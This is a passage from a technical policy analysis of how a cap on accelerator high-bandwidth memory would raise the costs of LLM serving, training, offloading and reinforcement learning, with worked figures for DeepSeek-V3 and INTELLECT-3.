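The newer models save memory in different ways. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers have a cache that grows with the text. The estimate for K3 comes from *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which assumes the size of the compressed list because Moonshot has not published it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 keeps only a recent window of text in 39 of its 48 layers. The figure in the table covers the other nine and uses the layer sizes Raschka lists in *kv cache calculations*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers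 share caches and store them mostly as 4-bit numbers. Its developers were responding to a shortage of HBM capacity, which a cap would restrict and which they name as one of the limits on how many requests a system can serve.

The weights have not shrunk in the same way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and stores its experts in 4 bits. Its weights therefore take up at least 800 GB, which would fill the memory of 10 chips with 80 GB each or 50 chips with 16 GB each.

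### Why memory limits decode

For each token, V3 reads 37 GB of weights at 8 bits, which would take 11 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic would take about 0.04 milliseconds, so an operator would need a batch of about 300 users to keep the processor busy. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates 295 for the H100.

The arithmetic intensity of reading the caches does not change with batch size. It is about 8 operations per byte in a model like Llama-3 70B, where eight heads share each key and value. V3 is unusual in that all 128 of its heads use the same compressed list, which raises the figure to about 240. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) likewise finds that latent attention has more than 100 times the arithmetic intensity of the original attention design. For V3, the space the caches occupy therefore matters more than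 the time spent reading them, because that space determines how many users can share each reading of the weights.

V3's mixture of experts makes large batches much more important, because an average expert receives only 8 of every 256 tokens, or one in 32. An operator who wants 295 tokens for every expert has to generate text for about 9,400 users at once. Yuan and Long call this factor of 32 the "MoE tax". It hardly matters in training, because a single batch contains millions of tokens. Ma and Patterson also observe that experts help training but increase the memory and communication that serving needs.

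The caches for 9,400 conversations of 4,096 tokens each take 2.7 terabytes, or 3.4 terabytes with the weights included. Training therefore needs less than three times as much memory as efficient serving, although it needs 14 times as much as the 8-bit weights alone. If the conversations average 32,768 tokens, the caches grow to 22 terabytes, more than twice the size of the training state.

A single server cannot come close to that. With 4-bit weights, eight 80 GB chips have about 240 GB left, enough for roughly 100 conversations of 32,768 tokens. Yuan and Long put the maximum for an eight-chip server at about 2,200 conversations of that length, but at 70 KB per token, that many conversations would need 5 TB.

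### How operators serve it at scale

DeepSeek uses separate groups of servers for prefill and decode, the two phases of serving. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes prefill units of four servers (32 chips) and decode units of 18 servers (144 chips). In a decode unit, each chip holds about two of the routed experts in every layer, and each user receives 20 to 22 tokens per second. The unit's large size lets each expert process tokens from thousands of users and leaves more of each chip's memory for caches.

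The SGLang team, which develops open-source serving software, reproduced the system on 96 H100s. The table shows per-chip throughputs, converted from the per-server figures in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), and adds a single-server result that Yuan and Long cite.

| Deployment | Chips per decode unit | Output tokens per second per chip |
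|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in production | 144 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek, test profile | 128 | 2,325 |
| LMSYS, 2,000-token inputs | 72 | 2,785 |
| LMSYS, 4,000-token inputs, partly simulated | 72 | 2,172 |
| LMSYS, baseline | 16 | About 540 |
| Single server | 8 | 78 |

vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per chip on 141 GB H200s. That is no better than the H100s managed with 80 GB, although the workloads may have differed.

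Yuan and Long calculate that the single server used about 0.6% of its peak 16-bit compute, compared with 20% to 25% for large clusters. By their formula, though, DeepSeek's production system reaches about 14%, and only the best LMSYS result reaches 20%. They also estimate that a million output tokens cost $21 on one server at a comfortable speed and $0.26 on the 96-chip cluster, a factor of about 80. Their paper promotes a rival kind of chip, and the comparison makes that chip look better than it should. The LMSYS baseline used only 16 chips per unit, yet it produced seven times as much output per chip as the single server did at its fastest. At Yuan and Long's price per chip-hour, the baseline would cost about $1.36 per million tokens, so software and the choice of only 16 users must account for much of the factor of 80.

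The comparison between 16-chip and 72-chip units is more relevant to a memory cap. LMSYS measured 5.2 times as much output per chip in the larger units and attributes the gain largely to batches four times as big, which fit because each chip held fewer weights. The bigger batches would explain at most a fourfold gain, even if decode steps took no longer, so better software must also have contributed. Still, this comparison comes closest to measuring what an operator loses when weights take up memory that caches could use.

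### What a cap does to the cost per token

Suppose each chip handles *B* conversations at once. A decode step takes a fixed time *F*, mainly to read the weights, plus a time *V* for each conversation. The step produces *B* tokens, so the chip time per token is

*V* + *F* ÷ *B*.

A cap reduces *B* and so raises the second term.

In DeepSeek's 144-chip units, each chip holds about 24 GB of weights. Routed experts take up 5 GB, and the other 19 GB consists of the attention weights, the shared expert, the few dense layers and the vocabulary tables, all of which every chip keeps in full. If buffers take another 4 GB, an 80 GB chip has 52 GB left for caches, and a chip under a 40 GB cap has 12 GB. Halving the memory cuts the space for caches by more than three-quarters because the weights and buffers still need the same 28 GB.

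DeepSeek's production figures imply that each chip was handling about 88 conversations, averaging about 5,000 tokens each, with 31 GB of cache in total. Only 34 would fit under a 40 GB cap. The resulting increase in cost depends on *F*. If reading the weights is the only fixed part of a step, *F* is about 7 of the 48 milliseconds between tokens, and the cost per token rises by a factor of 1.2. If the whole 48 milliseconds were fixed, the factor would be 2.6, but it must be lower because each conversation adds network traffic and a cache to read. Zhao and colleagues' figures put the traffic alone at about 0.23 milliseconds per conversation on DeepSeek's network, or 20 milliseconds for all 88, though the chip can do other work in the meantime.

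At 16 GB this layout fails, because the weights alone need 24 GB. DeepSeek's technical report describes an older layout with 320 chips, in which each chip holds one expert and groups of four chips split the attention weights. That would reduce the weights to about 7.5 GB per chip and leave 4.5 GB for caches. This is enough for 13 conversations per chip if the four chips divide each conversation's cache between them, which requires exchanging more data in every layer. If each chip kept a full copy instead, the number would fall to about three.

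A cap affects prefill less because prefill is usually limited by compute. But a 40 GB cap would still force DeepSeek to build larger prefill units, since each chip in its 32-chip units holds about nine experts and 42 GB of weights in total. Prefill also needs memory for activations. On 80 GB chips, LMSYS ran out of memory at 16,384 tokens per chip until it split each batch in two and overlapped the processing of the halves.

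### How operators could respond

Quantization is the easiest remedy. Converting most of the weights from 8 bits to 4 would reduce their size from 24 GB per chip to about 14 GB, and storing the caches in 8 bits would halve their size. The next table shows the effect of both changes for conversations of DeepSeek's average length. The cost factors are upper bounds because they assume that a smaller batch takes as long per step as a larger one.

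| HBM per chip | Conversations per chip at DeepSeek's precision | Highest cost factor | Conversations per chip with both savings | Highest cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 88 in use, room for 148 | 1.0 | Room for 355 | 1.0 |
| 40 GB | 34 | 2.6 | 126 | 1.0 |
| 16 GB | 13 | 6.9 | 44 | 2.0 |

So an operator with DeepSeek's traffic could fully absorb a 40 GB cap, if users accepted any loss of quality. Further savings would be smaller. Singh finds that simple cache compression methods lose quality faster below 4 bits, although more careful ones reach 3 bits with little loss. An operator whose memory is already full, perhaps because users submit long documents, has probably made these savings before any cap. With both savings in place, a 40 GB cap would still reduce the room for caches from 62 GB to 22 GB per chip.

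Operators can also discard cached tokens that seem unimportant. SnapKV, one method that Singh reviews, keeps about a quarter of the cache and nearly matches the full cache's average scores on long texts. But the discarded tokens can't be recovered, and accuracy can collapse when the answer depends on them. Paging, which allocates cache memory in small blocks, reduces wasted cache memory from 60% to 80% in older systems to under 4%. It is already standard, so it can't offset a new cap.

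Only developers can use the most effective cache compression. DeepSeek built the sharing between layers into V4.1-Flash during training and trained the model to tolerate 4-bit caches, so an operator cannot add these features to V3 by changing a setting. Moving caches to host memory helps with idle conversations, but V4.1-Flash still keeps the main caches of active conversations in HBM.

Wider sharding saves little memory because every chip still holds its own copy of 19 GB of weights. Doubling the decode unit to 288 chips would leave one routed expert on each and free 2.6 GB, enough for seven more conversations under a 40 GB cap. More chips also make uneven traffic a bigger problem, because the whole unit waits for the chip with the most popular experts. LMSYS increased decode throughput 2.5 times by rebalancing the experts and storing extra copies of busy ones, but those copies take up memory.

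The network also limits serving speed. Zhao and colleagues consider an ideal system with one expert per chip and 32 tokens per batch. Every token has to travel to nine experts and back in each layer, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second over 400-gigabit InfiniBand. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, where 72 chips share much faster links, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. A memory cap would therefore restrict an operator with fast links between many chips less than one with ordinary servers.

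### Whether serving or training suffers more

For DeepSeek, a 40 GB cap would make training about 1.3 times as expensive and decode 1.0 to 2.6 times as expensive, depending on how far it compressed the weights and caches. At 16 GB, training would cost 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. Decode costs could stay near their current level if small batches ran proportionally faster, but they could double even with both weights and caches compressed, and rise nearly sevenfold with neither compressed. On these figures, neither cap would limit training without also risking higher serving costs, and the greater risk is to serving.

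Smaller operators fare worse. An operator serving the 4-bit model to a few users on one server would need twice as much hardware at 40 GB and four times as much at 16 GB, both well above the training factor. An operator who fills an 80 GB chip with long conversations would lose 64% to 77% of the cache space at 40 GB, which could multiply the cost per token by 2.8 to 4.3. For V3 and R1, the cap probably hurts serving more than training. Models with caches as small as V4.1-Flash's would narrow the difference for long conversations, but a small operator would still need to buy enough chips to hold the weights.

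## Training from host memory: ZeRO-Infinity and MegaTrain

A cap on HBM does not cover host memory, so developers have another way to train under the cap: offloading, which keeps data in host memory and transfers it to the accelerator when needed. With a large enough training batch, nearly all of the transfer time overlaps with computation. Decode does too little computation for this, so offloading helps training under a cap much more than it helps serving.

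Rajbhandari and colleagues showed in 2021 that ZeRO-Infinity could offload training on a large cluster. MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues released in April 2026, is easier to follow because it runs on a single GPU.

### A training step in MegaTrain

MegaTrain keeps the whole training state in host memory, at 12 bytes per parameter. The GPU holds only the layer it is working on, the next layer, and some activations. Each training step has four parts:

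1. In the forward pass, the CPU sends one layer's 16-bit weights to the GPU. The GPU runs the whole batch through the layer, discards the weights and goes on to the next layer. Every few layers, it saves the activations.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works through the model in blocks, starting from the end. It fetches each block's weights again to recompute the activations, then fetches them a third time, in reverse order, to calculate the gradients.
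3. As soon as a layer's gradients are ready, the GPU sends them to host memory and reuses the space.
4. The CPU runs Adam and updates the weights in host memory.

The CPU does the update because Adam needs very little arithmetic for each byte it reads. Moving the optimizer states to the GPU and back would take longer than the calculation.

MegaTrain uses two sets of buffers to overlap transfers with computation. While the GPU computes with the weights in one buffer, the next layer's weights load into the other, and finished gradients move back to host memory. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second buffer, throughput fell by 31%, from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

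With this design, the GPU memory a model needs depends on its widest layer, not its number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues deepened a model from 28 layers to 180, it grew from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, but its GPU memory allocation stayed at 3.83 GB. Host memory limits the model's total size. The largest model they trained has 120 billion parameters, so its state takes 1.44 terabytes. They trained it on one H200 in a server with 1.5 terabytes of host memory.

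### How large a batch hides the transfer

According to *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the same design, the transfers can be hidden only if each layer arrives within the time the GPU takes to compute a neighboring layer.

Suppose a layer has *P* parameters in 16-bit precision, the link carries *B* bytes per second, and the chip does *C* operations per second. Fetching the layer takes 2*P* ÷ *B* seconds. Running *N* tokens through it takes 2*PN* ÷ *C* seconds, because each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The two times are equal when

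*N* = *C* ÷ *B*.

The break-even batch does not depend on the size of the layer. For a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second and a link that carries 50 GB/s, it is 20,000 tokens. Recomputing the activations has the same break-even point. Calculating the gradients takes twice as much arithmetic for each fetch, so it breaks even at 10,000 tokens.

Rajbhandari and colleagues reach the same ratio by another route. They estimate the share of time a chip spends computing as

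efficiency = *a* × *B* ÷ (*a* × *B* + *C*),

where *a* is the arithmetic intensity. For weights and gradients, they find that *a* equals the number of tokens in the batch. At 20,000 tokens the formula gives 50%, because it assumes that the chip never computes and transfers at the same time. With perfect overlap, the same batch would keep the chip fully busy. At 200,000 tokens, efficiency would be 91% even without any overlap.

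The figure of 50 GB/s is realistic for an H100 but not guaranteed. The 128 GB/s in the H200's specifications counts both directions of the link, so at most 64 GB/s can flow toward the GPU. *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique et al., 2025) reports 55 GB/s on a server with H100s and 25 GB/s on one with A100s. Software also affects the transfer rate. *10Cache* (Afroz, Khan et al., 2025) reports about 25 GB/s from pinned memory, which the operating system cannot move, but 10 GB/s from ordinary memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports a sustained rate of 15 GB/s over a link with a peak of 64 GB/s. Nvidia's GH200, by contrast, connects a GPU of the H100's generation to a CPU over a link that carries about 450 GB/s each way.

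The table applies the rule to these speeds. Its last two columns show what the break-even batch would mean for decode with LLaMA-3 70B and conversations of about 4,000 tokens.

| Chip and link | Trillion operations per second | Link speed | Break-even batch | Time per token in decode | KV caches in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, peak speed | 1,000 | 50 GB/s | 20,000 | 2.8 s | 27 TB |
| H100, typical training speed | 400 | 50 GB/s | 8,000 | 2.8 s | 11 TB |
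| H100, slow transfers | 1,000 | 15 GB/s | 67,000 | 9.3 s | 89 TB |
| A100, pinned memory | 312 | 25 GB/s | 12,500 | 5.6 s | 17 TB |
| A100, ordinary memory | 312 | 10 GB/s | 31,000 | 14 s | 42 TB |
| GH200 | 1,000 | 450 GB/s | 2,200 | 0.3 s | 3 TB |

Training batches are large enough for every row. MegaTrain processed between 130,000 and 520,000 tokens per step in tests on a GH200. DeepSeek-V3's training run put about 490,000 tokens through each chip between updates.

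In decode, a batch of 20,000 tokens means 20,000 simultaneous requests. Their caches would take 27 terabytes, about 190 times the memory of an H200. Each user would wait 2.8 seconds per token while the weights crossed the link, so a 500-token answer would take 23 minutes. The GH200 comes closest to being workable, but the caches would take 3 terabytes and it has only 96 GB of HBM.

The shortage of cache space may not last. If a dense 70-billion-parameter model had a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, 20,000 conversations would need only 73 GB. The model would still take 2.8 seconds per token, which might be acceptable for overnight jobs but not for a chatbot.

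A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch because all of its weights have to cross the link, including those a given token does not use. For DeepSeek-V3, the break-even batch on a single chip would be 18 times as large, or about 360,000 tokens. With expert parallelism, each chip fetches only its own experts. If the experts were split among 64 chips, each chip would need to supply fewer than 6,000 tokens.

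### Measured speeds on one GPU

MegaTrain's measured speeds are respectable but well below the hardware's peak. The table compares them with each chip's peak 16-bit speed, assuming 1,000 trillion operations per second for the GH200.

| GPU | GPU memory | Model size | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 96 GB | 7 billion | 284 | 28% |
| GH200 | 96 GB | 14 billion | 264 | 26% |
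| GH200 | 96 GB | 32 billion | Over 250 | About 25% |
| A100 | 80 GB | 7 billion | 128 | 41% |
| A100 | 80 GB | 32 billion | 114 | 37% |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 14 billion | 57 | 37% |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 14 billion | 30 | 21% |

Speed falls only slowly as the models grow. On the GH200, the 43-billion-parameter model with 180 layers ran at 227 trillion operations per second, 20% slower than the 28-layer version. Yuan and colleagues also report high utilization on the H200 for models with 72 and 120 billion parameters. The 120-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, so it requires less arithmetic than its size suggests.

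At 14 billion parameters, MegaTrain ran 1.84 times as fast on the GH200 as ZeRO-3 with offloading, the usual software for training from host memory. On the A100 it was about twelve times as fast, at 122 trillion operations per second against 10. Ratios this large depend as much on the older software's performance as on MegaTrain's. In a test of models with few but wide layers, PyTorch's FSDP started out faster than MegaTrain, at 501 trillion operations per second against 406. MegaTrain's advantage comes mainly with deep models, where the older systems move data less efficiently and eventually run out of memory.

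Models trained with offloading learned as well as those trained without it. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on math problems using MegaTrain answered 88.99% of test questions correctly, compared with 88.91% using ordinary PyTorch.

Even with offloading, one GPU can't replace a cluster. At 250 trillion operations per second, a single GPU would need more than 400 years to do the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's training run. Frontier developers therefore need offloading to work on thousands of GPUs at once.

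### Many GPUs sharing one host

Adding GPUs to a server adds computing power but no host memory bandwidth, so the GPUs must share what is there. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed the CPU as it converted a large layer to 16-bit numbers and copied it to a GPU. One GPU alone received 15.6 GB/s, but two at once received only 8.7 GB/s each. MegaTrain's multi-GPU mode adds to the demand on host memory bandwidth by sending a full copy of every layer to each GPU.

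SlideDP can instead send each GPU a different slice of the layer and have the GPUs exchange slices over the faster links between them. It also combines the GPUs' gradients before returning them to the host. On four H100s, it reached 1.8 to 2.0 quadrillion operations per second, or 45% to 50% of peak, for models of 4 to 72 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues also compared SlideDP with FSDP2, which kept the whole training state on the GPUs. Their speeds were within 1% for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and SlideDP was 11% faster at 14 billion. That result depends on batch size. Moving the state to the host left room for 256 sequences per GPU, while FSDP2 ran with 32, and the larger batch more than made up for the time spent on transfers.

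With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per GPU, a basic version of SlideDP trained a 14-billion-parameter model in about 16 GB of each H100's 80 GB. Without offloading, a server with eight 16 GB chips could hold the state of a model with only about 9 billion parameters. SlideDP also fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on four gaming cards with 24 GB each, at about half its speed on smaller models. So the small trainers who seemed most exposed to a cap on high-bandwidth memory can get around it if they can afford the host memory.

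At the prices Yuan and colleagues give, 1.5 terabytes of host memory would cost $7,500 to $18,000. After the 2026 surge in DRAM prices, it could cost around three times as much.

### ZeRO-Infinity on 512 GPUs

The largest test of offloading is still ZeRO-Infinity's, which used 512 V100s with 32 GB each. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that when one GPU fetched a layer and broadcast it to the others, only one link carried the fetched data, at 12 GB/s. They instead divided every layer among all the GPUs, so that all the links carried data at once. A server with 16 GPUs then received 48 GB/s in total, and 64 such servers received more than 3 TB/s.

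ZeRO-Infinity was about as fast as sharding without offloading at 500 billion parameters, close to the largest model that sharding alone could fit on the cluster. It also ran models of up to 20 trillion parameters. The cluster sustained over 25 quadrillion operations per second, 40% of its peak. At 20 trillion parameters, speed fell to 34 trillion operations per second per GPU, from a high of 49 trillion. Rajbhandari and colleagues attribute the drop to small batches, since host memory had so little room for saved activations that each GPU could process little more than one sequence at a time.

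These were speed tests, not full training runs, and chips have become much faster since. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a cluster of the same size with chips ten times as fast would need 30 GB/s of bandwidth per chip to slow memory, up from 3 GB/s. One H100 with its own link can reach that rate, but several sharing a host may not.

### When offloaded training is slow

Maurya and colleagues found a far higher cost when they trained a 20-billion-parameter model on four H100s:

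| Where the optimizer states were | Time per iteration |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 0.4 s |
| Host memory | 3.7 s |
| Flash storage | 67 s |

Offloading to host memory made each iteration nine times as long, and offloading to flash made it about 170 times as long, mainly because each GPU processed only 2,048 tokens before each update. At the reported rate of about 8 billion parameters per second, the CPU update alone would take 2.5 seconds, regardless of how many tokens the GPUs had processed. If each GPU processed 100 times as many tokens between updates, computation would take about 40 seconds, and the 3.3 seconds added by offloading to host memory would lengthen the iteration by only 8%.

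Maurya and colleagues' own software, MLP-Offload, spreads the optimizer states over local flash drives and a shared file system. It ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard software. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it needed a tenth as many A100s as training without offloading, but each iteration took 4.8 times as long. They count this as a twofold gain in cost-effectiveness, which is right only if both setups process the same amount of data per iteration.

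Older software can also leave a GPU idle needlessly. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) reports that ZeRO-Offload, a predecessor of ZeRO-Infinity, averaged 63% GPU utilization in a test on GPT-2. Utilization was always above 80% when the whole training state stayed on the GPU. If that whole difference became lost time, training with ZeRO-Offload would take about 1.3 times as long.

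### Offloading part of DeepSeek-V3's state

A developer with thousands of chips would have no reason to stream every weight from the host as MegaTrain does. The optimizer states are better suited to host memory, because training uses them only once per update. They took up 8 of DeepSeek-V3's 14 bytes per parameter, or 2.6 GB per chip.

An update happened roughly every 20 seconds. If the CPUs performed it, each eight-chip server would update 2.6 billion parameters. At the rate Maurya and colleagues measured, updating them would take 0.3 seconds, less than 2% of the step.

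The saved layer inputs could also be moved to host memory. Each is 59 MB per sequence, and in DeepSeek's layout a chip would send out and bring back about four of them in the 0.17 seconds it spends on the sequence. That requires about 3 GB/s, a small fraction of the link's capacity. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that moving saved activations to host memory slowed training by a factor of up to 1.2 for narrow models but had little effect on very wide ones.

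Under a 16 GB cap, the estimated memory per chip was 14.3 to 19.2 GB, so the run might not have fit. Offloading the optimizer states and most of the saved inputs to host memory would reduce this to between 8 and 12 GB. The developer could use the freed space for the buffers that let chips communicate and compute at the same time. Losing that overlap pushed the highest estimate of the training cost to 1.9 times the original, so offloading would probably keep the factor close to 1.3, with most of the increase coming from recomputation.

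This is an estimate for a run that nobody has tried. SlideDP's tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, and ZeRO-Infinity's used hardware several generations old. On a large cluster, the transfers could interfere with network traffic in ways these tests would not reveal, and one slow host could delay thousands of chips. But even if the CPU updates took five times as long as estimated, they would add less than 10% to the step time.

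### Serving with weights in host memory

An operator who cannot fit a model in HBM can offload some of its weights. *DAK* (2026) sets out when this is free. If an operation is limited by compute, as prefill usually is, the transfer can hide behind the arithmetic, much as in training. If memory bandwidth is the limit, as in most decode, the chip can read from HBM and the host at the same time, and the best share to keep on the host is

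host link speed ÷ (host link speed + HBM bandwidth).

An H200 with a 50 GB/s link can keep 1% of the data in host memory without slowing decode, and a GH200 can keep about 10%. Every gigabyte beyond that slows decode.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which a single GH200 served one model with 57% of its weights in host memory and another with 91%. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and a large batch uses nearly all the experts at every step. Moving all the offloaded weights over the link to the GPU would then take about 0.16 seconds per token for the first model and 0.8 seconds for the second. The GPU and its HBM drew only 200 to 250 watts during these runs, compared with 290 to 700 watts for models that fit in HBM, which is consistent with the GPU waiting for data.

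The waiting is worse on ordinary servers. *PipeMax* (2026) finds that weight transfers dominate the running time of offloaded inference even in offline work, where no user is waiting and batches can be large. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) proposes letting the CPU compute some layers, since in decode this can take less time than sending them to the GPU. Host memory can deliver about 200 GB/s to the CPU, four times what the link can carry. But reading a 140 GB model at that speed still takes 0.7 seconds per token, compared with 29 milliseconds from an H200's HBM.

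### Parking idle caches

Operators routinely offload the KV caches of users who are not waiting for an answer. When someone pauses to read a reply, the operator can move the cache to host memory or flash and bring it back for the next question. The same method lets many users ask about one document without the model reprocessing it each time.

*HBF Sucks?* (2026) describes offloading caches to flash as standard practice and notes that DeepSeek keeps caches on disk for its public service. Most reuse happens within minutes, but some caches are needed again only after tens of minutes, which is too long to hold them in HBM.

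Loading an offloaded cache back onto the GPU takes time. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* considers a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document, using Llama-3.1 405B. The document's cache is 33 GB and takes about 500 milliseconds to cross the link, while processing the question's 32 tokens takes 12.8 milliseconds on an H100 at peak speed. In measurements, transfers took up as much as 99% of the time before an answer began, and the GPUs drew only 28% of their rated power on average.

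Offloading is better than it looks in those figures, because they compare it with a cache already in HBM. Without any stored cache, the model would have to process the whole document again, which would take 26 seconds at the same peak speed, compared with half a second for offloading. Newer models shorten that half-second delay. DeepSeek-V3's cache for the same document would be 4.6 GB and would cross a 50 GB/s link in less than a tenth of a second.

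It is less clear whether flash is fast enough. *Swarm* (2026) describes the delay from host memory as generally manageable but finds that flash drives lack enough bandwidth. *Tutti* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B with 64,000-token inputs and found that GPUs sat idle for more than 70% of the response time when the caches came from flash. With recent serving software, loading the cache could take longer than recomputing it. A small model can reprocess a document quickly, so it gains less from storing the cache than a large one does.

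Parking caches does not solve the problem a cap creates for decode, because an active conversation needs its whole cache for every token. In DeepSeek's production system, each chip held about 31 GB of active caches and produced a token for every user in 48 milliseconds. Reading those caches from the host at 50 GB/s would take 620 milliseconds, 13 times as long. Under a cap, the operator would still have to run smaller batches, which would raise the cost per token. A developer training the same model, by contrast, could move much of its state out of HBM and lose only a few percent.

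### Capping host memory as well

A regulator could respond by counting host memory toward the cap, but the limit would have to be very low to stop a large developer. In the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, the optimizer states and saved inputs take about 50 GB per eight-chip server, while the servers in these offloading tests had between 250 GB and 2 TB of host memory.

Such a rule would also be harder to enforce than a cap on HBM, because buyers can add host memory modules later, and servers unrelated to AI use the same modules.

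Even under a strict limit on host memory, developers could keep optimizer states on flash drives. DeepSeek-V3's optimizer states would take 21 GB per server, and the drives in Maurya and colleagues' H100 server could read and write that much in 4 to 7 seconds, depending on how well the reads and writes overlap. This would lengthen a 20-second step by 20% to 35%, and a developer could reduce the delay by installing more drives. The limit would work much better against a university group training a large model on one server, which needs over a terabyte for the state and updates it with far fewer chips and drives. It would also remove the memory where operators store idle caches, so they would have to use flash or recompute the caches on chips that already have too little HBM.

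## Reinforcement learning, adapters and training without backpropagation

Sharding and offloading move the training state without shrinking it. Reinforcement learning, low-rank adapters and methods that never run a backward pass are the main kinds of training that need far less of this state or spend most of their time on the same work as serving. A memory cap that blocked ordinary training but spared serving would largely fail to restrict them, so it matters whether they can produce a frontier model from scratch or only change an existing one.

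### Generation's share of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each task in a batch, such as a set of math problems.
2. A checker scores the attempts, for example by comparing answers with known solutions or running code against tests.
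3. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the attempts that scored above average more likely.
4. The chips that generate attempts receive the new weights, and the loop starts again.

Generation runs on ordinary serving software, and only the weight update needs the training state. The table shows how much time generation takes, using figures from Gholipour and colleagues, *History Rhymes* (2025) and *ReFlow* (2026).

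| Source | Workload | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Math, up to 16,000 tokens per attempt | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *ReFlow* | Typical figure | About 80% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, earlier studies | Various | 70% to over 90% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, own test | Shorter answers | 49% |
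| Gholipour and colleagues, own test | Long reasoning | 58% |

Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning but accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation is slow because processors wait for memory during decoding, and because a few very long attempts can hold up a whole batch. *DORA* (2026), which covers the training of a model with about 500 billion parameters on thousands of accelerators, notes that the longest attempts are often the most valuable to learn from. Developers therefore have a reason not to cut them short.

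### INTELLECT-3's two groups of chips

Some developers run generation and updating on separate chips. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, on 60 servers with eight H200s each. They got the best throughput with 44 servers generating and 16 updating, so 73% of the chips did work that resembles serving. Each step used 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, allowed up to 65,536 tokens of context, and took about 25 minutes. Steps would have taken more than twice as long if the generating servers had not accepted new weights in the middle of an attempt.

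At 12 to 20 bytes per parameter, the training state would be 1.3 to 2.1 TB, or 10 to 17 GB for each of the 128 updating chips if they split it evenly. A 16-bit copy of the weights takes 212 GB, or 27 GB per chip on an eight-chip generating server. Each generating chip would hold more in weights than each updating chip holds in training state. The updating chips also need memory for activations. For a sequence of 48,000 tokens, the saved layer outputs took about 18 GB, and Senghaas and colleagues moved them to host memory to make room for 72,000 tokens. The move slowed training by only about 0.1%.

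A 40 GB cap would leave a generating server with 320 GB of HBM. After loading the weights it would have 108 GB for caches, down from 916 GB, and would have to run much smaller batches. The effect on the whole run is

cost factor = 0.73 × generating factor + 0.27 × updating factor.

In the DeepSeek-V3 estimates, a 40 GB cap made training cost 1.3 times as much and decode 1.0 to 2.6 times as much. Those multiples would make the reinforcement learning run roughly 1.1 to 2.2 times as expensive. If the cap did not affect generation, it would have to make updating about 4.7 times as expensive to double the cost of the whole run.

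A cap could hurt reinforcement learning more than public serving, because quantizing the model to make up for lost memory may be harder in reinforcement learning. The generating and updating chips must agree closely on the probability of each token. Senghaas and colleagues found that the two can disagree even with identical weights, and that the mismatch can crash a run after several days. Quantizing only the generating copy could widen the mismatch. If a public service could quantize its model and a training run could not, the run might cost 2.2 times as much while the service paid nothing extra. That is an upper limit, since developers can correct for some of the mismatch, as INTELLECT-3's training did by excluding tokens whose two probabilities were too far apart.

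The generating chips also don't need fast links to the updating chips. Sending 212 GB of new weights every 25 minutes takes about 0.14 GB/s per server, a small fraction of what one InfiniBand link carries. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an earlier project in the series, central servers made the updates while scattered outside machines generated the attempts. This low bandwidth requirement also matters for rules that isolate pods from each other.

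### Why reinforcement learning needs an existing model

INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had pretrained (taught to predict text from a very large collection). After fine-tuning on worked examples and then reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model scored 84.6% and 61.5% on the same tests.

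Reinforcement learning could not have produced the base model with any reasonable amount of compute. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that the usual algorithms learn about one bit from each attempt, however many tokens it contains, because the score is the only new information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, made 5.3 million attempts and so learned roughly 5.3 million bits. Pretraining supplies about one bit per token, and V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model with random weights would learn even less from reinforcement learning, because it would almost never solve a task, and there is nothing to learn from if every attempt fails.

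A cap that stopped pretraining would eventually stop the supply of new base models, but developers could keep improving the ones they had with reinforcement learning. This is a large gap in the cap's coverage, because reinforcement learning has become a main source of progress in reasoning and tool use.

### Low-rank adapters

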